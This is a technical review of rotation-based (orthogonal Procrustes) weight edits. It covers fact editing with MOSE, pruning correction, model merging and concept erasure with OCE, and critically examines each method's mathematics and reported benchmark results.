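Some orthogonal R takes A to B if and only if the two have the same Gram matrix. An edit is therefore exactly possible if and only if the desired outputs have the same lengths and mutual angles as the current ones. For a single fact with key k, old output y = Wk and new value v*, and with preserved outputs y₁, …, y_n, this means

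‖v*‖ = ‖y‖, and y_i · v* = y_i · y for every i

The new value v* must have the same length as the old value y and the same inner product with every output y_i that the editor wants to keep. The second condition means y_i · (v* − y) = 0, so the change v* − y must be perpendicular to every preserved output. When both conditions hold, the Householder reflection along v* − y maps y to v* and leaves the preserved outputs unchanged. With several edits at once, the new values must also have the same inner products with one another as the old values had.

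Each linearly independent preserved output removes one dimension from the possible changes. When only one dimension is left, the new value can only be y or its mirror image. When the preserved outputs span the whole output space, R must leave d independent vectors unchanged, so R is the identity and no edit is possible.

For example, suppose a layer with three outputs must keep (1, 0, 0) and change (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). A quarter turn around the first axis does this exactly, but it also sends (0, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 0). The only other orthogonal matrix that meets both requirements sends (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0). If (0, 0, 1) belongs to a fact missing from the editor's list, the edit changes that fact without increasing the measured error.

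Additive edits face a different condition. As in AlphaEdit, the update must send all the preserved keys to zero. Let p be the part of k that is perpendicular to those keys. If p isn't zero, then

ΔW = (v* − y)pᵀ / ‖p‖²

changes the output for k to v* and leaves the preserved outputs exactly as they were. It works for any v*, of any length and in any direction. The edit is impossible only when k is itself a combination of preserved keys, since linearity then fixes its output.

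So an additive edit has no freedom left once the preserved keys span the input space, while an output-side rotation has none once the preserved outputs span the output space. In W_out, where facts are usually edited, the output space is much smaller. With 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs, preserving 4,096 facts with linearly independent outputs leaves a rotation no freedom, but still leaves an additive edit 12,288 dimensions for new keys. In practice, preserved keys taken from a large sample of ordinary text fill both spaces, and either kind of edit becomes a compromise between making the change and preserving existing outputs.

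The length condition binds even when there is nothing to preserve. Xu and colleagues take their target values from the procedure behind ROME and MEMIT, a gradient search that doesn't hold the length of v* at the length of the old output. If v* is three times as long as y, then even a perfectly aimed rotation misses it by two-thirds of its length. Haruta and colleagues describe a variant of the formula with one scale factor for the whole matrix,

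s = (σ₁ + … + σ_d) / ‖A‖²

This helps when all the outputs are too short by the same proportion, but it doesn't help much when a single target is too long and thousands of other outputs should stay as they are.

### An example with two outputs

Consider a layer with two outputs and two perpendicular keys of length 1. The first key gives (1, 0), which the editor wants to keep. The second gives (0, 1), which the editor wants to change to (1, 0). The two outputs are √2 apart, and the request would put them in the same place, so no rotation can satisfy it. The formula gives the best compromise. Here

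M = λ(1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, 0)ᵀ(0, 1)

which is the matrix with rows (λ, 1) and (0, 0). Its only non-zero singular value is √(λ² + 1), and the best R turns the direction (λ, 1) onto (1, 0). That is a clockwise rotation by arctan(1/λ), which is 45 degrees for λ = 1 and 5.7 degrees for λ = 10.

| | Output to keep at (1, 0) | Output to move to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
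| Best rotation, λ = 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Best rotation, λ = 10 | (1.00, −0.10) | (0.10, 1.00) |
| Additive edit, any λ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With equal weights, both outputs end up 45 degrees from where they should be. With λ = 10, the preserved output hardly moves, but the edit largely fails. The second output is still 84 degrees from its target, and its distance to the target has shrunk by only 5%.

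The additive formula meets both demands exactly. If the keys are the coordinate axes, W is the identity and the edited matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Raising λ does not worsen the additive edit, because the two keys are perpendicular and the correction for one has no effect on the other. The edit does change the matrix's singular values from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0. The zero is unavoidable, because the request requires the layer to give the same output for both keys, which removes the difference between them.

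Because M has a singular value of zero in this example, a reflection fits the two requirements exactly as well as the rotation. For λ = 10, the reflection sends the second output to (0.10, −1.00), almost the opposite of where it started, while the rotation sends it to (0.10, 1.00). An editor who wants the smaller disturbance has to specify that separately from the objective.

### Why a tighter constraint can help

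Because a rotation can't match every set of targets, it also can't reproduce every error in them. Suppose a layer correctly outputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) for two inputs, but the editor has to estimate the targets from data and gets (1, 0) and (1, 0.2). An unrestricted matrix can match both targets only by doubling the second coordinate of every output, so an error of 0.1 in one target would turn (0, 1) into (0, 2). The best rotation for the same data turns every output by less than 3 degrees.

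Statisticians call a restriction with this effect a regularizer. It helps most when examples are few or noisy. With plentiful data, the errors average out, and the restriction mainly prevents changes that the data justify.

Ahmad and colleagues found a large effect of this kind, although they rotated the vectors passing through a model, not its weights. They asked eight language models to judge 1,500 factual claims in eight languages. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The models did best in English, and the smallest was close to chance on Arabic. For each of the other languages, they used half of the claims to compute the rotation that best aligned the model's vectors with those for the same claims in English. At up to three layers, they then subtracted the language's average vector, applied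 the rotation and added the English average.

On the other half of the claims, the rotation closed 75% of the gap to English on average. The smallest model's score on Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841, compared with 0.857 in English. An unconstrained linear map, fitted to the same pairs, made the models worse than no correction. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality constraint is responsible for the improvement. The unconstrained map probably overfitted, because a matrix with more than 9 million entries can match 750 pairs exactly. It is therefore a weak baseline, and beating it doesn't show that a rotation is better than other ways of constraining the fit.

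### Correcting a pruned model

Haruta and colleagues made a closer comparison. Structured pruning makes a network smaller by deleting whole columns of its weight matrices, which changes the layers' outputs. Their method, RCPU, runs a small set of texts through a layer and records its original outputs, Y, and the outputs from the remaining columns alone, Z. It then finds the rotation that brings Z closest to Y and multiplies the remaining weights by it. This is the Procrustes problem with A = Z and B = Y. The rotation can't restore the missing columns, but it can correct a shift in the overall direction of the outputs. After the removal of 30% of the columns in the treated layers, it lowered Llama-7B's perplexity from 21.9 to 18.4. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and the unpruned model scored 12.4.)

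The alternative was to choose new weights W* for the remaining columns by least squares, with a penalty for moving away from the old ones:

‖Y − W*X_K‖² + λ‖W* − W_K‖²

Here X_K holds the inputs to the remaining columns and W_K their old weights. With λ = 0 this would be an unconstrained fit, but Haruta and colleagues tried 13 values of λ from a millionth to a million and reported the best. Both corrections started from the same pruned columns. The table shows the rotation's lead, in percentage points, in average accuracy over seven language-understanding tasks.

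| Model | Sample texts | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 128 | 2.39 | 4.74 | 3.77 |
| Llama-7B | 512 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 128 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 4.16 |
| Llama-2-13B | 512 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Vicuna-7B | 128 | 4.55 | 2.45 | 5.61 |
| Vicuna-7B | 512 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The rotation performed better every time, and in all but one case its advantage shrank with more sample texts, as one would expect from a regularizer. Haruta and colleagues attribute the advantage to the rotations having fewer free parameters. Across all the layers they treated in Llama-7B, the rotations had 536 million, while the penalized fit had the equivalent of about 1.4 to 1.6 billion.

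On perplexity, however, least squares often beat the rotation with 512 samples. For Vicuna-7B with 30% of the columns removed, perplexity was 20.5 with least squares and 21.6 with the rotation. The sample texts and the perplexity test both came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, while the seven tasks used other material. The least-squares fit seems to have adapted the model to Wikipedia and made it somewhat worse on other material.

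Part of the rotation's lead may come from the way Haruta and colleagues chose λ. They took the value with the lowest perplexity on the texts they had used to fit the weights, which tends to favour penalties that are too weak. They argue that they had too few samples to hold some back. A stronger penalty might have closed some of the gap on the tasks.

Correcting the outputs didn't always help. On Llama-2-13B with 128 samples, Wanda-sp, a simpler pruning method that makes no correction, did slightly better than the rotation with 10% of the columns removed (67.7% against 67.2%) and with 20% removed (64.4% against 64.1%). But Wanda-sp also deleted different columns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rotation.

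These results apply only partly to editing. After pruning, the targets are the layer's own old outputs, and the remaining columns already come close to reproducing them. Adding a new fact requires moving a few outputs to values the layer has never produced, and a constraint that filters out errors in the data will also filter out part of that change.

### A penalty in place of a strict constraint

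An editor doesn't have to choose between an exact rotation and an unrestricted matrix. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Parameter to Representation*, work on model merging, which combines the weights of several specialized models into one. The merged model's final vectors differ from those of each specialist, and Wu and colleagues correct them with a matrix T that minimizes

‖TA − B‖² + β‖T − R‖²

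A holds the merged model's vectors, B holds the specialist's vectors for the same inputs, and R is the Procrustes solution for the two. The minimum again has a closed form:

T = (BAᵀ + βR)(AAᵀ + βI)⁻¹

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary least squares, and as β grows, T approaches the rotation. The formula has the same structure as the penalized fit that Haruta and colleagues used, but it pulls the solution towards the best rotation instead of towards the old weights.

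Wu and colleagues tested the correction on a merger of eight image classifiers. With β = 0 it overfitted and did poorly, especially when fitted to few images. A wide range of positive values worked well. The pure rotation did almost as well, so most of the benefit came from turning the vectors and a little from stretching them. With equal weight on all eight tasks, the correction raised average accuracy from 80.1% to 84.9%, or to 84.2% when fitted to only a tenth of the images. The images were unlabelled but came from the test sets, which probably inflates the results.

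With 1% of the images, a small neural network trained for the same purpose degraded less than the linear correction. The penalty offers limited protection with so few images because R is computed from those same images and is noisy too.

For editing, a penalty of this kind would let a new value differ in length from the old one, with β setting the size of the penalty. The edited matrix would then keep its norm and condition number only approximately. Xu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both require an exactly orthogonal matrix, so their edits preserve the norm and condition number exactly, but any error left by the formula remains.

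## Editing facts in language models by rotation

Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing (MOSE), which Xu and colleagues built on the Procrustes formula, writes each new fact into a language model by rotating feed-forward matrices. In the version of their paper published in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, they claim that MOSE improves sequential editing by 12.08% over current methods and retains 95.73% of a model's general abilities. But MOSE also chooses which layers to edit in a new way, so these results don't measure the effect of rotation alone.

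### The steps of an edit

MOSE takes its key k and target value v* from the procedure behind ROME. ROME edits the same layer for every fact, whereas MOSE picks a layer for each fact. For a single fact, it picks the layer with the lowest value of

‖v* − Wk‖ / (‖W‖ ‖k‖)

The numerator is the distance between the layer's current output and the target. The vector k holds the activations that enter W_out, so its length measures how strongly the layer responds to the prompt. Dividing by ‖W‖ makes layers comparable when their weights differ in size.

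This rule is not specific to rotation, and an additive editor could use it unchanged. The quantity ‖v* − Wk‖ / ‖k‖ is the size of the smallest matrix that can be added to W to send k to v*, so the rule selects the layer that needs the smallest additive correction relative to its weights. It does not test whether v* has the same length as the old output, which determines whether a rotation could reach v*.

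MOSE then edits the chosen layer and the layers directly before and after it. In each layer, it solves for the orthogonal matrix R that best balances producing the new value against keeping the outputs that should be preserved, then replaces the weight matrix W with RW. The next edit starts from the rotated matrices.

Xu and colleagues leave out some details that a replication would need. They don't report λ, the weight on preserved outputs, although a large λ can prevent a rotation from making the edit. They also don't explain how they divide the change among the three layers. Finally, the rule needs a target value for every candidate layer. Running a separate gradient search for each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers would probably take far longer than the editing times they report, so they must have used some shortcut they don't describe.

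### Results after 4,000 edits

Xu and colleagues edited 4,000 facts, one at a time, in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then tested the models on all the edited facts. They compared MOSE with six additive editors: ROME, MEMIT, EMMET, PRUNE, AlphaEdit and RECT, which keeps each update sparse to limit how far the weights drift. The table shows some of the results on CounterFact.

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
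|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B, MOSE | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.897 |
| LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit | 0.902 | 0.826 | 0.783 |
| LLaMA3-8B, PRUNE | 0.789 | 0.714 | 0.576 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ROME and MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MOSE | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit | 0.952 | 0.924 | 0.842 |
| LLaMA2-13B, MOSE | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.850 |
| LLaMA2-13B, AlphaEdit | 0.845 | 0.771 | 0.740 |

MOSE also led when each step edited several facts at once. After 500 batches of 10 CounterFact edits, LLaMA3-8B's reliability was 0.942 with MOSE and 0.822 with AlphaEdit. The smallest lead was on LLaMA2-13B after 100 batches of 100 ZsRE edits, where reliability was 0.875 with MOSE and 0.874 with AlphaEdit, though MOSE had higher locality (0.830 against 0.747). Xu and colleagues give a single figure for each result and don't indicate how much it would vary between runs.

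They also don't explain how they calculated the 12.08% improvement. It equals the relative gain over AlphaEdit in one result, where the reliability of LLaMA3-8B rose from 0.701 to 0.786 on ConceptEdit-Inter, a dataset that changes the definitions of concepts. Other relative gains over AlphaEdit in the same set of results range from 5% to 32%, so 12.08% is a fair indication of their size, whether or not it is an average.

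The 95.73% retention of general abilities is harder to check because Xu and colleagues don't break it down by task or by model, and an average of this kind could hide a large loss on one task. As the edits accumulated, scores on the four general tasks fluctuated and declined under the older methods but stayed fairly steady under MOSE.

Xu and colleagues also made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and compared the final-layer vectors for each edited fact with only that fact's update applied and with all the updates applied. The two sets of vectors formed separate clusters under RECT but nearly overlapped under MOSE, which suggests that MOSE's later edits barely disturbed earlier ones. But RECT is a weak comparison, since its reliability on CounterFact was only 0.569. The vectors might have overlapped under AlphaEdit too.

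MOSE took 18.60 seconds per edit on one A800 graphics processor, about the same as AlphaEdit (18.53) and longer than ROME (12.09). At that rate, 4,000 edits take almost 21 hours. Some additive editors are much faster. Ma and colleagues measured 0.10 seconds per edit for their own StableEdit, 0.07 for UltraEdit and 6.02 for AlphaEdit. They edited facts in batches of 100, so their times aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, but StableEdit and UltraEdit were faster than AlphaEdit by enough to matter in practice.

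### Which earlier model the locality score refers to

As written, the locality formula compares the model with its state one edit earlier, not with the original model. If the formula is right, a locality of 0.897 means the last edit alone changed about 10% of the answers to unrelated prompts, which would be a serious fault in a method meant for thousands of edits. If the comparison is instead with the original model, all 4,000 edits together changed about 10% of those answers, which would be a good result.

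ROME and MEMIT both scored exactly zero, which suggests that the comparison was with the original model. A collapsed model often gives the same useless output before and after one more edit, so it would score well by the formula if compared with its predecessor. The scores aren't conclusive, because a collapsed model's output could also change completely with each edit.

Even on the more favourable reading, the specificity score depends heavily on the test. Park and colleagues count an answer as preserved only if it is still the model's top prediction. They measured a specificity of 31.0% for instruction-tuned LLaMA3-8B after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while Xu and colleagues report 78.3% for AlphaEdit after 4,000 edits. Because the same editor can score so differently, MOSE's 0.897 can't be compared with results from other papers.

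### Layer choice and rotation

To test what layer selection contributes, Xu and colleagues ran three versions of MOSE on LLaMA3-8B, editing CounterFact facts in batches. One version rotated the fixed layer that ROME uses, another rotated only the layer chosen by the rule, and the full method rotated the chosen layer and its two neighbours. The fixed layer gave the worst results and the full method gave the best. Since all three versions use rotation, the differences come from the choice and number of layers.

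Choosing a layer for each fact also lets MOSE spread its edits over many matrices. It makes 12,000 rotations, three for each fact, while ROME puts all 4,000 of its edits into one matrix. If MOSE used LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers equally, each matrix would receive about 375 rotations. Xu and colleagues don't report how often the rule chose each layer, so some matrices could have received many more. An additive editor would probably also withstand more edits if it spread them over many matrices.

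The number of layers edited can't alone explain MOSE's lead over AlphaEdit, which normally edits five layers of LLaMA3-8B. But AlphaEdit uses the same five for every fact, while MOSE can edit a different part of the network.

The experiments don't include an additive editor that uses MOSE's layer choice. For example, AlphaEdit could edit the same three layers as MOSE for each fact, with the same keys and target values. Any remaining difference would then come from how the two methods change the weights. Running AlphaEdit and rotation on one fixed set of layers would also show whether rotation helps without the selection rule. The existing experiments show that MOSE as a whole did better than six older methods, but not how much rotation contributed.

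### Fixing the length of the new value

A more recent additive method shows that rotation isn't the only way to control a matrix's norm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, studied the simplest additive edit, which sends one key k to a new value v* without using statistics on old keys:

ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

They show that this edit changes the squared Frobenius norm of W by exactly

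(‖v*‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

The norm therefore grows when the new value is longer than the old output. If the two have the same length, the norm stays the same even though the edit is additive, but the condition number and the other singular values can still change.

In ordinary sequential editing, as the norm of W grows, the gradient search returns longer target values, and writing these into W increases its norm further. With MEMIT, the norm of the edited matrix in Llama-3 and GPT-J rose roughly exponentially with the number of edits. Liu and colleagues prevent this feedback by rescaling each target value before writing it, keeping its direction but setting its length to a fixed number, the typical length of target values in the unedited model. The norm of W can still change, but it can't grow without limit.

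On Llama3-8B, this one-line change increased the number of CounterFact edits MEMIT could make before collapsing from 400 to 1,500. For AlphaEdit, the number rose from 4,000 to beyond 21,000, the end of the dataset. Xu and colleagues stopped their one-at-a-time experiments at 4,000 edits, about where unmodified AlphaEdit begins to fail in these tests. A longer comparison between MOSE and AlphaEdit with fixed lengths would be much more informative.

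After 20,877 edits with rescaling to control the norm, Llama3-8B preferred the new answer to the old one for 98.0% of the edited facts, but its specificity fell from 89.8% to 60.4%. A ruined model gets about 50% on this kind of score, which only compares the probabilities of two answers. Llama3-8B had therefore lost much of its ability to distinguish the edited subjects from similar ones, even though its weights had stayed within a narrow range.

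Liu and colleagues compared their method with many editors, including UltraEdit, RLEdit and AlphaEdit, but not with MOSE. Ma and colleagues also left MOSE out of their tests of StableEdit. Xu and colleagues didn't test against UltraEdit, RLEdit or ENCORE. No independent team appears to have replicated the MOSE results.

### Fitting thousands of facts into a rotation

Each layer of LLaMA3-8B has 4,096 outputs, so 4,000 target vectors contain about 16.4 million numbers. A rotation of those outputs has only about 8.4 million free parameters, so it can't match arbitrary targets. An additive editor can change all of the roughly 58.7 million weights in W_out.

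The comparison overstates the difficulty MOSE faces, because MOSE rotates several matrices and no single one has to store every fact. Even so, its reported reliability of 0.989 would be surprising if an edit had to reproduce v* exactly.

A rotation can fall short of the target vector v* and still produce the right answer. A language model converts its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and reliability depends only on which token scores highest. Many different vectors lead to the same top token, and the search for v* tends to go further than necessary.

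Two experiments support this explanation. Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits, each to a fresh model, with and without rescaling the target value. The share of successful edits stayed the same for MEMIT and rose by one percentage point for AlphaEdit. Among the quarter of facts whose values rescaling shortened most, the share fell by 0.8 points for MEMIT and did not change for AlphaEdit. So the length of v* can vary considerably without affecting the answer.

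Much of the direction of the usual change in a token's vector is unnecessary too. Park and colleagues split this change into the part that lay in a plane they had chosen for its effect on the new answer and the part perpendicular to that plane. The part in the plane made up 24% of the squared length but raised the new answer's probability more than the perpendicular part did. Their additive editor, SUIT, confines each change to such a plane. After 1,000 edits, the new answer was the top prediction for 99.7% of the edited facts.

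SUIT also removes from each key what many subjects share, so that the edit depends mainly on what is specific to the subject. With both restrictions, specificity on LLaMA3-8B was 74.2%, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit. Most of this gain came from the restriction on the key. Specificity was 74.7% with that restriction alone and 44.6% with only the restriction on the value.

An output-side rotation changes a layer's output by (R − I)Wk, which depends on the key k only through the old output Wk. If the layer gives the same output for two subjects with different keys, an additive edit can separate them, but no output-side rotation can.

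This may help explain why MOSE does so well on paraphrases. If a question and its paraphrase already produce similar outputs at the edited layer, the rotation moves both to nearly the same place. However, the rotation could also spread an edit to other subjects. Suppose an edit changes the developer of Chrome from Google to Apple. If the layer's output for Gmail is similar to its output for Chrome, the rotation will turn both in a similar way. Real outputs encode many facts about a subject, so they rarely coincide, and MOSE's locality scores suggest that the problem was limited on the prompts Xu and colleagues used. A strict test on neighbouring subjects, like Park and colleagues', would be particularly useful for a rotation-based editor.

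### Benchmark scores and real answers

Editing benchmarks tend to overstate how often an edited model would give the right answer in normal use. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed this with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets. Six editors were used to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, with each edit applied to a fresh copy of the model. About 96% of such edits succeed under the usual editing tests, but the average success rate was 38.5% when the model had to answer in the ordinary way.

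The usual tests make the task easier in several ways. The tester gives the model only the question, in the same words used for the edit. The tester also uses teacher forcing, supplying the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first name wrong, the tester replaces it with the right one before the model continues. The tester then cuts the model's answer to the length of the correct one and gives credit for partial matches.

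Yang and colleagues changed these conditions on Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The scores are percentages for single edits, and the fine-tuning method is a variant called FT-M.

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
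| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another language model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Answer runs to a natural stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

The largest drop for ROME came from letting the model finish its answer. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, went off topic or contradicted themselves. One model correctly answered "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Contradictions are a serious problem, but some of the other errors are formatting faults that a developer could fix by teaching the model when to stop, so the last row may understate how often the edit stored the fact.

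The gap was smaller on CounterFact, which tests short completions. For single edits to Llama-3-8B, ROME's score fell from 99.9% to 87.7% when the model answered normally, and MEMIT's fell from 99.8% to 88.2%. But the gap can be much larger after many successive edits. After 1,000 QAEdit edits to the same model, fine-tuning scored 92.5% on the usual test and 22.9% with normal answers. ROME had already collapsed, scoring 3.4% on the usual test and 0.1% with normal answers.

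These results are directly relevant to MOSE, though Yang and colleagues didn't test it. Xu and colleagues used EasyEdit, a common editing toolkit, and took their definitions of reliability, generalization and locality from a 2023 paper by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues. Yang and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of the testing procedure they criticize. Xu and colleagues don't say whether their models generated answers freely, so the 0.989 score may have been measured under teacher forcing.

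MOSE's paraphrase scores are another reason to replicate the results. When Yang and colleagues edited single CounterFact facts in fresh copies of Llama-3-8B, ROME scored only 42.2% on paraphrases and MEMIT 51.6%, even on the usual test. Xu and colleagues report 98.6% for MOSE after 4,000 edits to one model, almost the same as on the original prompts. On ZsRE, MOSE scored slightly higher on paraphrases (0.997) than on the questions it had edited (0.996). Similar outputs for rephrased prompts might explain some of this, but so might easier paraphrases or more lenient scoring. Testing MOSE and AlphaEdit on the same prompts, with the edited models generating freely until they stop on their own, would show how much of MOSE's lead remains in ordinary use.

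## Erasing concepts from image generators by rotation

Orthogonal Concept Erasure (OCE), which Sun and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, removes objects, styles and people from image generators using the same Procrustes formula as MOSE. It also has a new objective and uses data that some competing additive methods don't use, so rotation is only one of three possible reasons for its results.

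### How a prompt steers the picture

In Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, the text vector c_i of each token gives a key W_k c_i and a value W_v c_i. At a given place in the unfinished picture, with query q, every token gets a score q · W_k c_i. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights a_i that add up to 1, and the layer outputs

a₁W_v c₁ + a₂W_v c₂ + …

The keys therefore determine how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, and the values determine what it adds there. In "a cat on a sofa", replacing the value of "cat" with that of "dog" would put a dog's features where the cat would have been. Changing the key of "cat" would change which parts of the picture the word affects, if any.

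OCE rotates only W_k, so even the erased word keeps its old value. The evidence on editing keys is mixed. *ConceptSplit* (2025), which teaches a generator new subjects from a few pictures, found that changing the keys made the attention weights noisy, so it trains only the values. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities and computed an overall score that is high only if a face detector stops recognizing the erased people and still recognizes the others. The score was 83.8 when they trained only the keys, 83.7 at best with only the values, and 89.8 with both. Sun and colleagues don't report results for rotating the values.

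Tokens other than the target's name also carry its meaning, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

### Additive erasers

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the least-squares method of Gandikota and colleagues, looks for the ΔW that minimizes

‖(W + ΔW)C₁ − WC*‖² + ‖ΔWC₀‖²

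Here C₁, C* and C₀ hold the text vectors of the targets, the anchors that replace them, and the retained concepts. The two terms share one ΔW, so each additional target can increase the error on the retained concepts.

In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove that error with the null-space constraint from AlphaEdit. A long list of retained concepts leaves little room for the edit, so they estimate how far the erasure alone would move each concept and keep on the list only those it would move more than average. They add slightly altered copies of these, and hold the outputs constant for the marker that opens every prompt and for the empty prompt. When they erased Van Gogh's style, these steps reduced the change in pictures in the styles of four other artists, measured by FID, from 50.4 to 29.4.

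MACE, by Lu and colleagues, starts with a least-squares edit that removes traces of the target from the surrounding words. It then trains a small LoRA update for each target and merges the updates with another least-squares fit. RECE, another additive method, alternates between closed-form edits and a search for text vectors that still produce the target, and erases those vectors too.

### Replacing the addition with a rotation

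OCE's simplest version keeps UCE's objective and requires the new matrix to be RW, where R is orthogonal:

‖RWC₁ − WC*‖² + ‖RWC₀ − WC₀‖²

This is a Procrustes problem, and its solution is R = UVᵀ, from the singular value decomposition of

M = W(C*C₁ᵀ + C₀C₀ᵀ)Wᵀ

Sun and colleagues fill C₀ with neighbouring concepts chosen for the task, such as 100 celebrities to keep, and with every token in 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. The formula needs only the average of ccᵀ over these tokens, a matrix K₀ that takes three seconds to compute and can be reused for every later erasure. MEMIT uses the same kind of statistic to protect old facts in a language model.

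The rotation can bring the new key for "cat" closer to the old key for "dog", even though it can't bring the two new keys closer together. This can change the picture because the queries don't rotate with the keys, so a place in the picture that used to respond to "dog" may now respond to "cat".

### The subspace objective for many targets

When 100 celebrities share the anchor "celebrity", the plain objective asks for 100 different keys to move to the same point. A rotation can't do this, because it keeps them all apart. Sun and colleagues therefore replace the individual vectors with subspaces. Let Π_t be the projection onto the subspace spanned by the targets' outputs, and Π_a the same for the anchors. Then I − Π_a projects onto everything perpendicular to the anchors. OCE chooses the R that maximizes

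‖RΠ_t − (I − Π_a)‖² − ‖RWC₀ − WC₀‖²

Sun and colleagues describe the first term as keeping the targets out of the region perpendicular to the anchors. Expanding the squares turns the problem into maximizing tr(RᵀM), with

M = −(I − Π_a)Π_t + WC₀C₀ᵀWᵀ

This is the version in the appendix's derivation. The main text reverses the order of the two projections, which, with R = UVᵀ, would give the inverse of the intended rotation. The appendix's description of the implementation also uses the reversed order, so determining which version produced the results would require checking the released code.

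The case of one target and one anchor shows what the objective does. (The calculations that follow are not in the paper.) Let t and a be their outputs, scaled to length 1, and leave out the preservation term. The part of t that lies outside the anchor's direction is b = t − (a · t)a, so M = −btᵀ and

tr(RᵀM) = −b · (Rt)

This is largest when Rt points exactly opposite to b:

Rt = −b / ‖b‖

That vector is perpendicular to the anchor, so the best rotation sends the target entirely into the region it was supposed to avoid. For example, if the anchor is a = (1, 0) and the target is t = (0.50, 0.87), the two start 60 degrees apart. The edit moves the target to (0, −1), which is 90 degrees from the anchor.

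The description and the formula disagree because the projection onto the rotated subspace is RΠ_tRᵀ, not RΠ_t. With RΠ_tRᵀ in the objective, the best choices would be Rt = a and Rt = −a, as the description suggests. But R would then appear twice in the term that matters, so the Procrustes formula would no longer solve the problem.

Adding the preservation term back changes the outcome. In the simplest case, the term resists rotation in every direction equally, which adds κI to M. Suppose the target starts 30 degrees from the anchor and the erasing term has weight λ. The table shows the angle between the target's new output and the anchor's old output.

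| λ/κ | Plain objective | Subspace objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20° | 16° |
| 2 | 15° | 0° |
| 3 | 12° | 16°, on the other side |
| 5 | 8° | 90° |

The plain objective brings the target steadily closer to the anchor, while the subspace objective does so only up to a point and then overshoots. When λ/κ passes 4 in this example, the best orthogonal matrix becomes a reflection, and the target jumps to the perpendicular position. A target that starts more than 45 degrees from its anchor makes this jump before it reaches the anchor.

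The real preservation term resists some rotations much more than others, and Sun and colleagues don't report where the targets ended up. They mention that erased concepts "may fall into intermediate semantic regions" and fail to match their anchors precisely, which they attribute to working with subspaces. The calculation suggests, more specifically, that this happens because the erasing term's optimum does not place the target at the anchor.

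Their tests of different anchors fit this account. With 100 erased celebrities, the overall score was 95.5 with "celebrity" as the anchor, 95.3 with "person", 95.1 with "car" and lowest, at 93.6, with the empty prompt. Success evidently didn't require a sensible replacement, although a bad one would hardly lower the score, since a picture of a car counts as a successful erasure of a face.

Sending a key away from its anchor can still erase a word effectively. In the perpendicular position, the new key is more than 90 degrees from the old one, so a query pointing in the old key's direction now gives the word a negative score. The softmax then gives the word little weight at that place in the picture. If this is how OCE works in practice, the target's name has little effect and the rest of the prompt determines the picture. Measurements of the attention weights could confirm this, but Sun and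 colleagues don't report any.

### Objects, styles and celebrities

Sun and colleagues ran most of their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4. To test object erasure, they removed each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, from a separate copy of the model. The anchor for "cat" was "dog", for example, and the anchor for "airplane" was "sky". CLIP then classified 200 pictures per class. The table gives average accuracies in percent. A good eraser gives low accuracy on targets and high accuracy on the other classes.

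| Method | Target, first five classes | Target, last five | Other classes, first five | Other classes, last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.07 | 99.20 | 98.69 | 98.57 |
| OCE | 4.61 | 0.78 | 98.68 | 98.50 |
| MACE | 8.32 | 8.66 | 96.92 | 97.79 |
| UCE | 14.00 | 13.09 | 98.51 | 98.38 |
| RECE | 16.89 | 18.35 | 98.52 | 98.38 |
| SPEED | 21.82 | 3.81 | 98.47 | 98.29 |

OCE had the best averages, but UCE and MACE erased automobiles more thoroughly than OCE did, and SPEED did better on deer. SPEED's poor average on the first five classes comes mostly from airplanes and birds, where CLIP still recognized 57.8% and 38.5% of the targets.

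The figures for MACE and UCE match those Lu and colleagues published in 2024. Lu and colleagues also tested three synonyms for each erased class. CLIP still recognized the object in 10.5% of the pictures generated from synonyms after erasure with MACE and in 23.2% with UCE. Sun and colleagues left out the synonyms, so it is unclear whether a model that can no longer generate an "airplane" would still generate an "aircraft".

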